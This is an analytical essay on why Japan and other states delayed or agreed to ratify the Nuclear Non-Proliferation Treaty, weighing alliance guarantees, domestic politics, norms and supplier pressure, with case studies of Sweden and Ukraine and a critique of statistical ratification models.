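The Soviet Union also wanted Japan to sign. In September 1969 its premier, Aleksei Kosygin, told Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi that he could not understand why the only nation to have suffered atomic bombing was unwilling to sign. Aichi answered that Japan could arm itself with nuclear weapons but had sworn not to, and he put off the decision, according to The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in '69* (2007).

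By early 1970 nearly a hundred states had signed. Japan's government feared that holding out longer would make others suspect it of wanting a bomb, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Pocketbook*. It also thought it could press its demands more effectively by signing before the treaty entered into force that March.

### The conditions and what Japan got

Japan had been making those demands since the treaty was in draft. In April 1967 Takeo Miki, then foreign minister, asked the American ambassador for a disarmament article, measures to protect states without nuclear weapons, and inspections of the nuclear powers' civilian plants. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969) concluded that the superpowers had accepted almost everything Japan asked for, including regular review conferences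 and a right to withdraw. It probably overstated Japan's influence, since Mexico, Sweden and others had asked for some of the same things.

When Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970, it issued a statement covering disarmament, the security of non-nuclear states and peaceful nuclear energy. The government promised to watch developments in all three areas before ratifying, but it explicitly tied the ratification procedure to only one demand, that Japan's inspection terms be no worse than any other member's.

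Japan wanted the same inspection terms as Euratom, whose members had negotiated as a group and kept their own inspectors. It began talks with the IAEA in 1972 but insisted on calling them preliminary, because formal negotiations would have started the treaty's eighteen-month deadline for an agreement. In November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed its agreement, the IAEA accepted in principle that Japan should have the same methods and amount of inspection as Euratom, provided that it set up a comparable national system of accounting for nuclear material. The detailed understanding they reached in February 1975 gave Japan what it had asked for, at least on paper. Two months later, one of the ruling party's policy chairmen was still complaining that Japan needed to build the national system.

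The statement also insisted that nobody should restrict a peaceful nuclear activity, or refuse to supply one, just because it could help to make weapons. That covered reprocessing and fast breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more plutonium than they consume, although the statement named neither. Article IV gave Japan the general principle but did not remove the American veto over Japan's used fuel. Under a 1972 agreement the United States could intervene in Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai, and in 1977, a year after Japan ratified, the Carter administration objected to its opening.

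Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called this "a life or death issue". A memorandum for Carter's national security adviser warned that a refusal would make the Japanese question the value of belonging to the treaty. In September the two governments agreed that the plant could run for a two-year trial while Japan postponed its plutonium breeder programme. The United States had no such veto over members of the European Community, so Japan had won equal treatment on inspections but not the same freedom to use its fuel.

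Disarmament was probably not the real obstacle to ratification. The government's own records suggest that it wanted to avoid upsetting hawks in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), although in public it said it was waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm, as The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) reports. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal Foreign Ministry memorandum, says that the disarmament situation had improved since 1970. The ministry could point to the 1972 agreements limiting missile defences and long-range missiles, and to a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests, but its judgement was generous because the superpowers were still adding warheads.

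Japan gained least on the security of non-nuclear states. Its signing statement stressed that the nuclear powers must not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them, and Japan had to repeat much the same appeal when it ratified. Its position was awkward because it relied on American nuclear threats for protection. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's talking points, *Foreign Minister Miyazawa-Secretary of State Kissinger* (1975), show that officials wanted to restrain non-aligned countries that were proposing a protocol on non-use, and to keep the American deterrent intact.

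The signing statement did not ask Washington for a new guarantee. LDP politicians added that condition in 1975.

### The split in the ruling party

Opponents of ratification in the LDP wanted to keep what they called a free hand on nuclear weapons. The most vocal was Minoru Genda, an upper-house member who had helped plan the attack on Pearl Harbor. Critics pointed out that the treaty would bind Japan until 1995, while the United States could end the alliance at a year's notice. Some also feared that inspectors would leak industrial secrets.

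The Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974) called the free hand an illusion, arguing that a Japanese bomb was neither practical nor wise. In the January 1975 memorandum, officials wrote that they could not rule out Japan one day needing nuclear weapons, but that it could then withdraw under Article X. For these officials, the exit clause made ratification easier to accept.

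Kakuei Tanaka, prime minister from 1972 to 1974, did not press for ratification. In March 1973 he told the Diet that Japan could not hold offensive nuclear weapons, but that this did not mean it would hold no nuclear weapons at all. Miki, who had presented Japan's demands in 1967, replaced him in December 1974 and on 24 January 1975 announced that he intended to ratify the treaty. The LDP began debating it a week later.

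Miki's position in the party was weak, so he needed to offer the doubters something. In April his foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, went to Washington and agreed three points with Kissinger: the security treaty served both countries' long-term interests, American nuclear forces were an important deterrent against attack on Japan, and the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. They had settled the wording from written notes, but Miyazawa asked LDP leaders to pretend that the talks were purely oral.

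Arita, who chaired the party's national security commission, wanted this stated publicly. According to the ministry's record of a meeting on 14 April, *NPT Issue* (1975), he had told Prime Minister Miki that the party's agreement on the treaty would depend on a joint statement on the alliance when Miki visited Washington, and Miki had consented. Arita also argued for a loose interpretation of the ban on admitting nuclear weapons.

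Yasuhiro Nakasone, now the LDP's secretary-general, wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack non-nuclear states. In April 1975 he told a senior diplomat that ratification depended on this promise, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The NPT Issue (Views of LDP leaders)* (1975). As head of the Defence Agency he had overseen another secret study of a Japanese bomb, and Clark's memoir, *Life Story*, describes him as the leader of hard-liners who wanted to keep the nuclear option. His demand may have been sincere or a way to delay, but he and the party's vice-president had already approved sending the treaty to the Diet, which received it on 25 April.

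Miki kept his side of the bargain in August. In the *Joint Announcement to the Press Following Discussions With Prime Minister Miki* (1975), President Ford reassured him that the United States would defend Japan against armed attack, "whether by nuclear or conventional forces". In the same document, Miki said he intended to bring about ratification "at the earliest possible opportunity". Ford's pledge closely followed Miyazawa's points from April and added little to what Johnson had already promised Sato. The United States gave up almost nothing by making it, but Arita had asked only for a public restatement.

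Even so, the Diet carried the treaty over in June and again in December 1975, according to the chronology published with the notebooks of Kazuhara, the diplomat in charge of ratification. The treaty had been before the Diet for more than nine months when the Lockheed scandal, in which an American aircraft maker had bribed Japanese politicians, broke in February 1976. Lanoszka attributes some of Miki's difficulty to the scandal, but it can't explain the delays in 1975.

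The opposition parties mattered more by then. The centrist Komeito party favoured ratification, and a Socialist delegation visiting the United States in November 1975 promised to ratify. Within the LDP, Sato had declared before his death in June 1975 that it was time to ratify. Miki and Miyazawa ended the deadlock by giving the LDP's moderate hawks the American statement they wanted, although the most hawkish members kept demanding more. The lower house approved the treaty on 28 April 1976 and the upper house on 24 May.

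### How far Washington pressed

The clearest American request came in 1973, when officials were drafting a joint statement for Tanaka's meeting with Nixon. The Americans proposed a sentence in which Tanaka would tell Nixon that Japan would ratify. They dropped it after the Japanese answered that LDP members were divided and that the sentence would look like submission to American pressure, which would make early ratification harder.

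Nixon was unlikely to press Japan to ratify, since by Lanoszka's account he had even supported the prospect of a nuclear-armed Japan as a counterweight to the communist powers. India's nuclear test in 1974 revived American interest in the treaty, but officials reviewing policy that June thought Japan unlikely to build a bomb soon. In spring 1975 the Ford administration privately told Miki's government that it hoped for early ratification. When Arita asked whether Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify quickly, Miyazawa said that the Americans seemed reluctant to speak out, though he sensed that they wanted Japan to join. The LDP's vice-president, Shiina, had heard that ratification was a low priority for the Americans. Ford praised the decision only after the Diet had voted, calling it "a singularly important event in the life of the treaty" in his *Statement on the Japanese Diet's Approval for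 Ratification of the Treaty* (1976).

Lanoszka concludes that the Ford administration pushed Japan less hard than it could have. He thinks trade sanctions would have hurt the American economy too, and that open pressure would have caused a backlash in Japan. But Washington had leverage through nuclear fuel, since Japan bought about 90 per cent of its imported uranium and enrichment services from the United States.

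American officials may not have needed to mention that Japan could lose its fuel supply. Since 1971, American contracts with foreign buyers had allowed the United States to stop supplying enriched uranium if its obligations under the treaty required this, and a side letter confirmed that the clause applied to Japanese customers. Japan's Foreign Ministry used this as an argument for joining. A warning that Japan could lose fuel it already received comes close to coercion as defined here, even if nobody in Washington repeated it.

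But the legal threat was weaker than the ministry implied. States outside the treaty could still buy fuel under safeguards, and almost all of Japan's nuclear material was already under safeguards, according to the same memorandum. Opponents such as Nozawa, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, therefore had some reason to say that Japan could stay out and still buy fuel. The ministry's stronger argument was that suppliers were tightening their terms after India's nuclear test and had begun to favour treaty members.

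### Fitting the explanations to the dates

Miki's arrival in office best fits the timing of Japan's ratification. The treaty had made little progress under Tanaka, but within two months of taking over, Miki had announced plans to ratify it and opened the debate in his party. He could act quickly because the IAEA had accepted the principle of equal inspections in 1973.

The inspection terms explain why the government was unlikely to ratify before February 1975. The understanding on them came only about two months before the treaty reached the Diet, which suggests that they were the last official obstacle. They cannot explain the following year of delay, when the remaining disputes were about politics and security.

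Confidence in American protection was probably not the decisive reason Japan moved toward ratification in 1975. Saigon fell five days after the Diet received the treaty, and opinion polls that year showed little Japanese confidence in American guarantees. The renewed pledge mattered mainly because it helped Miki with his party, and ratification still took another ten months.

The need for nuclear fuel became a stronger motive for ratification after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, because Japan got three-quarters of its imported oil from the Middle East and planned to use much more nuclear power. This helps explain why the nuclear industry came to favour the treaty. But Japan had already depended on American uranium before the embargo, and that had not persuaded Tanaka to seek ratification.

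Officials also feared isolation. They wanted to submit the treaty to the Diet before the first Review Conference opened on 5 May 1975, partly because Japan had campaigned for such conferences and could not vote there without ratifying. West Germany and its Euratom partners ratified three days before the conference opened, while Japan attended only as a signatory. The deadline explains why officials hurried that spring, but Japan took another year to ratify after missing it.

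Public opposition to nuclear weapons had been strong since 1954, when fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. It may have helped make a bomb politically difficult, but because it was strong throughout the six years, it cannot explain why Japan delayed ratification or why it eventually ratified. Some of the treaty's critics also opposed nuclear weapons. The Communists, for example, objected that joining would prolong Japan's subordination to the United States. When the Diet's foreign affairs committees approved the treaty in 1976, both passed resolutions telling the government to observe the three non-nuclear principles in all circumstances, whereas Arita had wanted a looser interpretation.

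## Domestic coalitions, norms and national identity

In Japan a change of prime minister did more for ratification than any American message, and West Germany signed within weeks of Brandt taking office. Several political scientists think most governments likewise gave up the weapons option because of who was in power and what those people wanted for their country, and that outside rewards and threats worked only on leaders already inclined to respond. A memo from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, finds little evidence for the rival view that the superpowers imposed the treaty by offering guarantees and threatening to remove them. Taiwan fits that finding, because the Americans applied most of their pressure after Taiwan had ratified.

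### Coalitions that need foreign trade

In *Nuclear Logics*, the political scientist Etel Solingen links nuclear choices to how leaders stay in power. Some build coalitions by promising growth through exports, foreign loans and foreign investment. A weapons programme endangers all of these, because it invites sanctions and alarms investors and trading partners. Other leaders depend on protected industries, state enterprises, the army and nationalist feeling. They have less foreign business to lose, and a bomb can be popular at home. Solingen expects the first kind of coalition to avoid nuclear weapons and the second to be tempted by them.

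She tests this argument on nine states, covering the period since the late 1960s. In East Asia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built their economies on exports and did not build a bomb, while North Korea made self-reliance its official doctrine and built one. In the Middle East, Iran, Iraq, Israel and Libya were all suspected of seeking nuclear weapons, but Egypt was not.

North Korea is evidence against treating protection as the main cause of nuclear restraint. It had two nuclear-armed patrons, yet it took an interest in the bomb long before it had serious reason to fear losing them. Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil turned away from nuclear weapons without a superpower guarantee. Solingen's *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers, calls nuclear umbrellas neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. She does not dismiss alliances. Japan's ruling party relied on the American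 alliance so that it could concentrate on economic growth, though she thinks Japan's abstention had too many causes to attribute it to any single one.

Her argument may also explain why Taiwan gave in to American demands more readily than other governments did. Its rulers needed export markets, foreign investment and large currency reserves to survive their diplomatic isolation.

Taiwan and South Korea are also the biggest problem for Solingen's theory. Both started weapons programmes while their leaders were building export economies, so her theory is better at explaining why the two governments stopped than why they began. Even then, South Korea's Park stopped because Washington was threatening his growth strategy, which makes her theory partly an account of when coercion works. That brings it close to Miller's argument about sanctions.

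Iran also fits Solingen's theory badly. The German political scientist Harald Müller (2008), in *Zwischen Macht und Gerechtigkeit*, recalls that the shah's nuclear programme had both civilian and military purposes, and that Ayatollah Khomeini at first ended it as un-Islamic. The shah courted Western business and Khomeini did not, so each did the opposite of what Solingen would expect. A security explanation fits better, because Iran revived the programme during its war with Iraq, after Iraq had attacked it with chemical weapons and nobody had come to its aid.

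Poland may provide a new test of these explanations. Uppsala University (2026) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk has indicated that the country might consider acquiring its own nuclear weapons. Poland's economy depends on trade with the rest of Europe, so Solingen should expect it not to go beyond discussing them. Scholars who emphasise security guarantees should expect its interest to grow as confidence in American protection falls.

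### Leaders who want a bomb

Jacques Hymans thinks the question to ask is why any states have nuclear weapons, rather than the usual one of why so few do. Nobody can work out in advance how acquiring a bomb will affect a country's security, so in his view the few leaders who go ahead act on a conviction about their nation's identity. His chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* sorts those convictions by how the leader sees the nation's main rival and how high the leader ranks the nation relative to that rival.

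| | Rival belongs to a wider community with us | Rival is our opposite |
|---|---|---|
| **We are at least their equals** | Sportsmanlike nationalist | Oppositional nationalist |
| **We rank below them** | Sportsmanlike subaltern | Oppositional subaltern |

Only oppositional nationalists are likely to want a bomb, because only they feel both fear and pride. Fear makes leaders overestimate the threat, think about it more crudely and want to act quickly. Pride makes them believe that their nation can stand up to the threat. A leader who feels fear without pride has more reason to look for a protector.

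Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* studies leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. Australia is the most useful case for judging the alliance account, because it had an American alliance throughout. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted to keep the nuclear option open and signed the treaty reluctantly in February 1970. Gough Whitlam took office in December 1972 and ratified it the next month. The American guarantee had not improved in between, but relations with China had, so the change of leader is not the only possible explanation.

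Argentina refused to join until 1995 and secretly built an enrichment plant, which many foreigners took as part of a weapons programme. Hymans argues that its leaders did not want a bomb and were defending their independence. If he is right, refusing the treaty is poor evidence of wanting nuclear weapons, and some of the states that the superpowers penalised for staying out posed little danger.

In Verdier's model, leaders do not want a bomb when the disadvantages of building one outweigh the benefits, so they need no reward to join the treaty. Herzog (2025), by contrast, argues in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that every state gives something up by legally renouncing nuclear weapons, because nobody knows what dangers will come later. The two views are compatible, since a prime minister can have no wish for a bomb and still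 hesitate to bind successors, as the Japanese argument over a "free hand" showed.

Hymans's method risks circularity, because a researcher may label leaders oppositional nationalists on the grounds that they built a bomb. Testing the theory requires evidence of their outlook from before the decision, or from speeches on other subjects. The theory also explains decisions to build better than it explains hedging, which is what most of the treaty's more worrying candidates were doing. The Swedish, Japanese and West German governments all explored or protected the nuclear option without the passion Hymans describes.

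### How a norm could restrain a state

Other scholars argue that the treaty's main effect was to turn a weapon that many officers and politicians had considered normal into one that respectable states did not seek. Maria Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* uses social psychology to distinguish three ways this could happen. Under persuasion, leaders change their minds about what nuclear weapons are worth. Under social conformity, they still see some value in the bomb but care more about winning approval or avoiding disapproval. Under identification, they copy a state or group they want to resemble or stay close to. Her cases are Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany.

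The distinction matters most when the treaty is in trouble. A persuaded government should stay non-nuclear even if others cheat. A conforming one may reconsider once other states stop caring, and one that identifies with a particular country will watch what that country does. On the alliance account, all three should respond mainly to how reliable they think their security guarantee is.

But outsiders cannot tell the three apart while every state complies, and even private records seldom show whether a minister was convinced or only embarrassed. Social conformity also comes close to the explanations it is meant to replace, because approval and status are benefits that a state would not get if it refused. That makes them inducements by the definition used here, though nobody has to pay for them. Libya is the weakest case for a norm, because it gave up its weapons programme only after 28 years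 in the treaty and a decade of sanctions.

Müller and Andreas Schmidt tried to measure the norm's effect by counting, in Müller and Schmidt (2010), *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*. Müller's 2008 article, which draws on their work, lists 26 states that took some step towards nuclear weapons and then stopped. The steps range from feasibility studies to finished bombs. He makes three observations about them:

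- Only Algeria, Libya, Iraq, Iran and Nigeria began weapons activities after the treaty was concluded, and none of them was a democracy. (Iran is not one of the 26.)
- Only Canada, Norway and Indonesia stopped before the treaty negotiations.
- Sixteen of 25 states had no alliance guarantee when they gave up. Müller does not explain why this total is one lower.

He adds that most of the European allies gave up their nuclear ambitions at a time when the American guarantee looked unreliable. NATO was moving away from its threat of immediate massive retaliation, and Europeans wondered whether the United States would still use nuclear weapons to defend them.

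Lanoszka finds that, of about thirty states that at least considered nuclear weapons, over half were aligned with the United States, and only China, North Korea and Romania had defence pacts with the Soviet Union. This is compatible with Müller's count, because Lanoszka includes states that went on to build a bomb and "aligned" is a looser term than "guaranteed". Lanoszka's figure concerns which states became interested, while Müller's concerns which gave up. Together they suggest that an alliance did not reliably stop states from being interested in the bomb, and that states could lose interest without one.

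Müller's before-and-after comparison is striking, but it cannot separate the norm's effect from other causes. Supplier restrictions and credible American sanctions arrived in the same decade as the treaty. Many of the states able to pursue nuclear weapons had also done so by 1968, which left fewer to begin afterwards. van der Meer (2011), in *Not That Bad*, credits the treaty with creating a moral taboo, but he admits that economic and technical barriers probably slowed the spread too. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* counts more than twenty states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1970, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea have them now.

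Müller also links renunciation to democratisation. New democracies wanted acceptance abroad, and giving up the bomb was a way to break with the old regime. This explanation fits Argentina and Brazil, but South Korea less well, since Park cancelled the reprocessing plant in 1976 and the country became a democracy only in 1987. Taiwan closed its reactor as it was starting to democratise, but under American pressure.

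*The Domestic Politics of Nuclear Choices*, a review essay, warns that findings like these could become a "laundry list" unless scholars connect them. Some of the connections are visible in Sweden and Ukraine.

### Sweden's long postponement

Sweden belonged to no alliance and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. In 1954 its supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for tactical nuclear weapons. The Conservatives and some prominent liberals agreed. The governing Social Democrats were divided. Foreign Minister Östen Undén and the party's women's federation opposed a Swedish bomb, while Prime Minister Erlander at first leaned towards one.

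Either choice could have split the party, so Erlander put off choosing. From 1958 the government funded research on protection against nuclear weapons but not on designing them. The distinction was loose, since scientists had to understand nuclear weapons to protect people from them, and they learned a good deal of what a designer would need to know. In 1959 a party committee, with the young Olof Palme as its secretary, recommended that Sweden keep postponing the decision.

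Waiting helped opponents of a Swedish bomb. In a 1957 poll supporters slightly outnumbered opponents, but by the mid-1960s opponents were far ahead. The armed forces also lost enthusiasm, because a bomb would have competed with aircraft and ships for money. Swedish diplomats were also becoming known for their work on disarmament. In 1961 Undén proposed at the United Nations that states without nuclear weapons should jointly promise not to acquire them, and from 1962 Alva Myrdal argued for a test ban in Geneva. This diplomacy would have made it very awkward for the government to build a bomb. In 1968 parliament endorsed the view that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's security interest.

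Some of this looks like the persuasion Rublee describes, and some like a party avoiding a quarrel until it went away. Either way, Swedish opinion had turned before the treaty existed. Sweden supports Müller's argument in that it stopped pursuing nuclear weapons during and after the negotiations. But Swedes were helping to write the norm by then, so the treaty can hardly have changed their minds, though it gave the government a respectable way to end the debate.

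Alliance protection may still partly explain why Sweden did not build a bomb. Sweden secretly prepared to receive Western military help, and its planners came to assume that the United States would not let the Soviet Union take the country. American reactor fuel, sold for peaceful use only, also made a domestic plutonium programme look expensive, which probably weakened the case for a bomb. The informal protection explains less, because Sweden had begun those secret contacts by the early 1950s, shortly before its supreme commander asked for nuclear weapons.

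### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear stockpile in the world on its territory. Moscow kept operational control, but HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, notes that Ukraine could have developed the weapons into an independent force. The country had a large missile industry but no plant for enriching uranium or making warheads.

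In its declaration of sovereignty in July 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, Ukraine's parliament promised that the country would be non-nuclear. The promise was partly meant to help Ukraine leave the Soviet Union, because a country with missiles controlled from Moscow would not be fully independent. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine committed to joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state as soon as possible.

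Ukraine then demanded more in return for disarming. Russian politicians were questioning Ukraine's borders, and Ukrainian deputies asked why their country should hand its weapons to the state it feared most. In November 1993 parliament declared that the Lisbon promise to join the treaty did not bind Ukraine, and offered to give up only 36 per cent of the launchers and 42 per cent of the warheads.

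Washington made better relations depend on disarmament, and Ukraine badly needed better relations because its economy was collapsing. In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that all the warheads would go to Russia. In return, Ukraine would receive reactor fuel for the uranium in them, at least 175 million dollars of American help with dismantling, and security assurances once it joined the treaty. Parliament approved accession that November by 301 votes to 8, and Ukraine acceded in Budapest on 5 December. There, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to attack it, but did not commit to fight for it. Russia broke its promises in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022.

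Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) describes the norm's effect more specifically than Müller does. Ukrainian officials claimed that Ukraine owned the weapons as an heir to the Soviet Union, but not that it was a nuclear power. The treaty had no category for such a state, and keeping the arsenal would have made Ukraine an outlaw in the eyes of the Western governments whose recognition it wanted. The treaty limited the choices that Ukrainian leaders thought they had, so they bargained over the terms of disarmament.

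This order of events allows a rough estimate of how much each lever mattered. Ukraine made its non-nuclear promise before anyone offered it money, so compensation cannot explain that promise. But the 1993 vote shows that the promise alone would not have been enough. Pressure and payment together probably explain why Ukraine disarmed in 1994 instead of haggling for years. The alliance account implies that a state in Ukraine's position with no guarantee would have kept the weapons. Ukraine gave them up, but they would have taken time and money to make usable, and in the meantime they gave it less protection than their number suggests.

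### Why a count of ratifications does not settle it

Verdier tested ratification dates and found that the number of states that had already ratified had no noticeable effect on when the others did. If norms grow stronger as more states accept them, this result seems to count against Rublee and Müller.

One difficulty in measuring a norm's effect is that the states still outside a treaty tend to be more reluctant than those that have joined. Suppose that 60 of 100 states are willing, each with a 60 per cent chance of ratifying within a decade, and 40 are reluctant, each with a 10 per cent chance. In the first decade 36 willing and 4 reluctant states join, or 40 per cent of the total. That leaves 24 willing and 36 reluctant states. If nothing else changed, only 18 of these 60 would join in the second decade, or 30 per cent. If the growing membership raised every remaining state's chance by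 a third, 24 would join, which is 40 per cent again. The overall rate would be the same in both decades even though the norm had a large effect on every remaining state. Control variables help only as far as they capture what makes a state reluctant.

A total also treats all members as equal, whereas both Rublee's identification and ordinary diplomacy suggest that some members matter more to a government than others. Egypt was waiting for Israel, and twenty more ratifications from elsewhere made little difference to it. The total also rises every year, along with other things that might have moved governments, such as supplier restrictions after India's test, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

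Verdier's result counts against the simplest version of the norm argument, in which governments join because everybody else is joining. It is weak evidence about whether a norm made leaders stop wanting the bomb, since they could change their minds years before or after they ratified. Ukraine, for example, promised in July 1990 not to have nuclear weapons but acceded in December 1994, when the terms were settled.

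## Which states ratified early and which late

Verdier used about a dozen variables to explain when states ratified, including the number of earlier ratifications, superpower guarantees, dangerous neighbours and American aid. If these factors influenced governments in general, and not only in a few well-documented cases, ratification dates should vary with them.

### Estimating the yearly chance of joining

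Almost every state eventually ratified the treaty, so comparing members with non-members reveals little. Researchers can instead study how long each state waited, using event-history models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. A state adds one observation for every year it stays outside the treaty and leaves the data once it ratifies. The model estimates the chance that a state still outside will join in a given year, and how much an ally or a rival changes that chance.

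Verdier's main model covers 157 countries and excludes the five recognised nuclear powers. The countries spent a combined 1,246 years waiting, and 151 of them ratified, so in an average year about 12 per cent of those still outside joined. He used a Cox model, which compares each state that ratifies with states that have waited equally long and not ratified. The model assumes that each factor multiplies the rate of joining by the same amount at all times.

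A formal American or Soviet promise to defend a country raised its rate by 71 per cent. An enduring rivalry, meaning at least six military disputes with the same country within twenty years, cut the rate by 41 per cent. Membership of the Rio Pact, the alliance between the United States and Latin America, cut it by 57 per cent. If a state with no guarantee and no rival had a 10 per cent chance of joining each year, these effects would work out roughly as follows:

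| Kind of state | Chance of joining in a year | Chance of having joined after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, no rival | 10% | 41% |
| Guarantee only | 17% | 61% |
| Rival only | 6% | 26% |
| Guarantee and rival | 10% | 41% |
| Rio Pact member, no rival | 7% | 32% |

A state with both a dangerous neighbour and a superpower protector joined about as fast as a state with neither.

### Allies, rivals and Latin America

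The estimated effect of guarantees depends on how the model treats Latin America. The Rio Pact is also a superpower guarantee, and Verdier found no statistically significant effect of guarantees until he separated its members from other protected states. He has no firm explanation for the difference but suggests a "love-hate relation" between Latin America and the United States.

Latin American governments could also renounce nuclear weapons through their own regional treaty, which opened for signature in 1967. But this alternative doesn't explain the main holdouts, because Argentina, Brazil and Chile did not fully accept the regional treaty until 1994. Ratification times also varied widely around the average. Four of the six countries that Verdier names as quick ratifiers (Mexico, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia) belonged to the Rio Pact.

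American aid made little difference. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much countries vary, raised the rate of ratification by only 4 per cent. Even that small effect is doubtful, because aid appeared to slow ratification until Verdier removed a variable for democracy.

Richer and more populous countries took longer to ratify. A one-standard-deviation increase in income per head cut the rate of ratification by 35 per cent, and the same increase in population cut it by 23 per cent. Verdier infers that countries able to afford a bomb were harder to persuade. But rich countries such as West Germany and Japan also had nuclear industries that worried about inspections, so wealth might have delayed ratification even where nobody wanted a bomb.

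Way and Sasikumar had already studied the timing of ratification in *Leaders and laggards* (2004), which Way presented at McGill University. In the 2007 version of their work, they agree with Verdier that threatened countries joined later.

Their approach has one advantage over Verdier's because, according to *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020), they considered how a dangerous environment and a defence pact work together. Verdier's model gives a guarantee the same proportional effect everywhere, so it treats Iceland and South Korea alike, although an ally's promise should matter much more to a country that expects an attack.

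### The slump and the revival

Verdier also found that the rate of joining halved between 1977 and 1991, when the nuclear suppliers were divided and the IAEA's inspections were weak. In another version of the model, the rate in 1991–2002 was 131 per cent higher than before. He attributes the revival to the suppliers reuniting and to stricter inspections.

The end of the Cold War could explain the revival equally well. Verdier treats it and the suppliers' reunion as the same event in his data, so his model cannot separate their effects.

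Another difficulty is that the method compares states that have waited equally long to join. Most could have joined from 1968, so those with the same wait are in the same calendar year, and comparing them cannot show whether one period differed from another. The estimates for each period must therefore come largely from countries that became independent later. Former Soviet republics, most of which joined within a few years of independence, probably account for much of the jump after 1991.

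In *Membership*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) argues that American pressure does not explain changes in treaty membership over time well. Using membership data, he finds that states joined more readily when the non-proliferation regime looked effective, judged by its number of members, the strength of its inspections and enforcement, and its record of cooperation. In effect, he extends the assurance problem from a state's neighbours to all the treaty's members.

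Kaplow's finding fits the 1980s, when inspections were weak. It fits the early 1990s less well. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme exposed the inspectors' failure just as membership began to grow quickly, and the Additional Protocol, which strengthened inspections, came only in 1997. However, the forced dismantling of Iraq's programme was a rare display of enforcement.

The years after India's test in May 1974 fit Kaplow's argument less well. O'Mahoney finds that the test gave sceptics in Italy and Japan an argument for delaying ratification, because the regime seemed not to be working. Yet Italy, West Germany, South Korea and Japan all ratified within about two years.

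O'Mahoney attributes this to a change in the suppliers' policies. In January 1969 President Nixon told his National Security Council that there was to be "no arm twisting of other states" over the treaty, and he repeated this in a written order the next month. Five days after India's 1974 test, Kissinger ordered a review of the policy. That August the head of the US arms control agency, Fred Iklé, proposed concentrating on Japan and Italy because they were close to a decision. Canada went further and made its uranium sales to Italy conditional on ratification.

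Most of the treaty's first 46 parties ratified after Nixon took office, while his officials were under orders not to press any government to join. This is good evidence that many governments needed no American pressure. Verdier believes this was true of states that gave up little by joining. Several of the countries that ratified soon after the policy changed could have built a bomb.

### Closeness to the United States

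Gibbons explains differences between states by how embedded they were in the American-led order, meaning how closely their preferences and values matched Washington's. She sorts states into four groups, from highly embedded to antagonistic. She expects American diplomats to persuade close partners with simple requests, but to need rewards or personal appeals from leaders to persuade more distant states. She expects the United States to use coercion mainly against antagonists.

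Gibbons (2022), in *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, relies mainly on case studies of Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, and concludes that American diplomacy was decisive in all four. *The Hegemon's Toolkit*, a Belfer Center summary of that work, also reports a statistically significant link between a state's affiliation with the American-led order and its commitment to the non-proliferation regime. But this result covers later agreements as well as the treaty, so it shows how much states accepted, not how quickly they joined.

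Close partners may also have wanted the same things as Washington from the start, so a polite request might only appear to persuade a government that had already decided to ratify. Nor did close partners always ratify quickly. Japan took eight years from the treaty's opening, and Israel, which Sukin's (2023) review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* counts as highly embedded, never joined.

Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) debate Gibbons's book with her in *Roundtable Review 15-35*. Miller, one of the reviewers, thinks she finds little coercion because she counts implicit threats as diplomacy. He points out that the United States and Canada implied to Japan that its nuclear supplies were at risk, and that a personal appeal from an American president can make a government worry that refusing would damage relations.

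Gibbons largely accepted this. She replied that many of the tools she had called diplomatic were probably coercive, and that the United States coerced its friends privately and its opponents publicly. If so, her categories partly measure how openly it applied pressure.

### Why a guarantee fits two explanations

Verdier's variable for guarantees is 1 if a superpower had a formal duty to defend a country that year and 0 otherwise. A client that ratified because it felt safe and one that ratified because it feared losing its protector both count as 1, so the 71 per cent is compatible with either explanation. It is also compatible with fear of losing nuclear fuel, because many American allies bought their reactors and uranium from the United States.

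The guarantees also come from two very different alliances. The Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies, which had little choice, had all ratified by the time the treaty entered into force. West Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, the American allies at the centre of the dispute over motives, did not ratify until 1975 or 1976. The average may therefore reflect Soviet control and the small NATO members much more than the states that mattered most.

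The security guarantee variable does not explain why Italy signed the treaty in 1969 but ratified it only in 1975. Italy had belonged to NATO since 1949, so its guarantee was the same in both years. The supply of Canadian uranium had changed, but the data do not include it.

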